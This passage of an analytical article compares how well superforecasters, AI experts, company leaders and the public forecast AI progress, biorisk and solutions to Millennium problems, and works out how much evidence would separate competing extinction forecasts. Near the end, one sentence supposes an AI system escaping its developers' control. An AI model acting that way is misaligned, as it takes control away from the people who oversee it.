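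The institute then sorted participants into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median risk estimates for 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of the long-run risk estimates, so the most accurate participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate. Forecasting skill may still matter for long-run questions, because 38 results, many of them easy to get right by predicting no change, may not be enough to separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

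### Capabilities that arrived early

Forecasters had underestimated AI before the tournament too. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began collecting forecasts of the best AI scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, progress on tests such as MATH fell in the far upper tail of what AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. The superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margin. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt writes that he has become somewhat more optimistic that experts can forecast well, given a little training and the right incentives.

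Todd found a similar order among forecasts of the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but were still too low. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. They can see their own unreleased models, so they may have had better information rather than better judgement.

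Todd is a member of the institute's monthly panel, and his forecasts were higher than most. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd attributes some of his errors to misreading exponential progress, in which going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He chose which forecasts to compare, so his ranking of groups is less systematic than the tournament's scoring, but misses this large would show up under most methods.

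People who follow AI closely did not always underestimate its progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, analysed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most of them recruited through X and an AI newsletter. Some gave 80% intervals. Half of the 421 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

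| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| Fixing software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
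| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the result, which is close to the ideal. Epoch AI later raised the score for computer tasks from 66.3%, so the share in that row may be out of date. The forecasters predicted test results well but did poorly on revenue, which grew nearly fivefold in a year. Their median for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck, because forecasts made before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024 were about 30% too low and later ones were about 10% too high.

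Forecasters of biological risk were similarly surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments only after 2030. Within months, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had already done so in April 2025. Most forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, even though the question was in the specialists' own subject.

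### Two famous problems in one autumn

The largest miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey thought that AI would not solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its monthly panel about the same prize. According to *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All four professions, the superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

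On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved one of the Millennium problems, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids always give smooth solutions. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million dollar* explains that the agents found a case in which they do not, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Lean's community certified it the next day. AI had solved two Millennium problems 28 years before the researchers' median date.

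A median date of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026, so one early arrival could be bad luck. Todd's own forecast included a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But luck is a less plausible explanation when the forecasts of test scores, revenues and the virology result all missed in the same direction.

Sensible arguments led panelists to inaccurate forecasts. Those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years, and that known techniques can solve olympiad questions, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says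 the credibility of that statement influenced his answer most. He gave 40% by 2030, twice the panel's median.

A cruder method also did well. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians thought this was a joke because he had only two data points, and describes the estimate as conservative now. One good guess doesn't validate the method, because nobody keeps a list of the equally crude extrapolations that failed.

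Forecasters who foresaw the proofs may nevertheless be scored as wrong on the panel's question. Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. No proof from 2026 can therefore meet the 2027 deadline. Someone who correctly expected AI to solve a problem in 2026, but gave 90% for 2027 without reading the rules, will have a Brier score of 0.81, against 0.01 for the median expert. A 2026 proof might also miss the 2030 deadline, since the only earlier prize came more than seven years after the solution appeared. Some of the panel's low probabilities may therefore have reflected the prize rules and not doubts about AI.

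The forecasting site Metaculus asked about the same milestone under different conditions. Its question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The 17 people who had answered by June 2026 gave a median date of December 2035. Because the conditions differ, the gap between 2035 and 2054 could overstate or understate how much the two groups disagreed about AI.

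### What the errors say about the gap between groups

Nearly all the groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and in 2022 the superforecasters were further off than the AI experts. Answering habits can't easily explain that gap, which reflects different beliefs about AI. In the olympiad question, participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, and a habit of writing 5% for anything unlikely does not lead someone to name an earlier year.

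This explains only part of their disagreement about extinction. In the survey that followed the tournament, the experts' probability of extinction was nine times as high, mostly because they thought extinction more likely if AI could replace human labour. Their higher probability that such AI would exist by 2070 contributed little, and test results are mainly evidence about whether it will exist. If both groups now became certain that it would and changed nothing else, the experts would put the probability of extinction at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%. The ratio would fall from nine to six, but the gap would grow from about one percentage point to five.

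In the 2023 debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the sceptics thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity, but they gave a higher probability than the concerned group to AI solving a famous mathematical problem by 2030. The two 2026 proofs appear to meet that condition, which would make the sceptics' forecast the closer one on this question.

### How many trials it would take

Scoring can distinguish between two forecasts of an ordinary event fairly quickly, but it would take far longer for the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A hypothetical observer could compare them by watching a long series of technologies, each with the same independent risk of killing nearly everyone, and somehow surviving every disaster. If the observer started with no preference between the forecasts, they would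 be about 95% sure of one once the outcomes were 20 times as likely under it as under the other.

A technology that causes no extinction is slightly more probable on the superforecasters' figure, and one that does is much more probable on the experts':

$$\frac{1-0.0038}{1-0.03} \approx 1.027 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.03}{0.0038} \approx 7.9$$

Each harmless technology multiplies the odds in the superforecasters' favour by 1.027, so reaching 20 to 1 takes $\ln 20 / \ln 1.027$, or about 112 of them in a row.

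Disasters would sometimes happen, though, so the better measure is the average movement in the logarithm of the odds. If the superforecasters are right, each technology moves it towards them by

$$0.9962 \ln 1.027 - 0.0038 \ln 7.9 \approx 0.0187$$

and if the experts are right, each moves it towards them by

$$0.03 \ln 7.9 - 0.97 \ln 1.027 \approx 0.0361$$

Dividing $\ln 20 \approx 3$ by these figures gives about 160 technologies in the first case and 83 in the second. These are averages, and chance could easily make the required number larger. If the experts are right, there is about a 46% probability that at least three of 83 technologies cause extinction, the minimum needed for the odds to reach 20 to 1.

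The forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 can be tested only once. If AI has not caused extinction by then, the odds will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of 1.027, which should move someone who was undecided between the two forecasts from 50% to 50.7% in the superforecasters' favour. If it has, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The tournament also asked about a catastrophe, which would leave survivors to score the answers. The experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%, so one catastrophe would favour the experts by about 5.6 to 1, while a century without one would favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1.

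### From test scores to catastrophe

With no direct test available, one reason to trust the group that forecasts nearer questions better is that forecasts of risk depend partly on forecasts of capability. In the biorisk study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI then matched it, years before most of the experts expected. By the experts' own reasoning, this raised the risk to 1.5%, and anyone who had forecast the capability correctly would have started nearer that figure. The monthly panel's experts likewise gave a much higher chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress was rapid than if it was slow.

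Some forecasting skill may also be general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites evidence that using people's track records can substantially improve accuracy, although extending this to long-range questions remains an open problem. Superforecasters earned their reputation across many political subjects, which suggests that good forecasting habits can carry over from one subject to another. But their results on AI since 2021 suggest that these habits carry over less well to a fast-changing technology.

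More direct evidence suggests that accuracy on one question does not simply carry over to others. Besides the near-zero correlations in the tournament, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on the 2025 tests. Someone can expect high test scores soon and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because they think the tests measure little that matters. High scores would be consistent with that person's forecast. The median forecasts Epoch AI collected were also nearly exact on two tests but only about half of actual revenue, so accuracy did not carry over even from tests to sales within a single year.

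Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now, although many badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. This mildly supports economists who expect AI capabilities to affect the economy slowly, but it doesn't test their forecasts for rapid progress. Slow adoption by firms would also do little to protect against an AI system that someone uses to make a weapon, or one that escapes its developers' control.

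Capability results should therefore help a good deal in deciding whose dates to trust, but much less in deciding who is right about what very capable AI would do. Economic results are more relevant to the second question because they concern consequences, but ordinary growth and mass death depend on different mechanisms. Forecasts of smaller harms would be a better guide, though still a slow one. If one forecast put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another put it at 1.5%, it would take nearly 250 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favor the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

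The tournament's next questions, including ones on nuclear weapons, public health emergencies and labour force participation, resolve in 2030. The institute plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views about long-run risk. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which domain experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to one.
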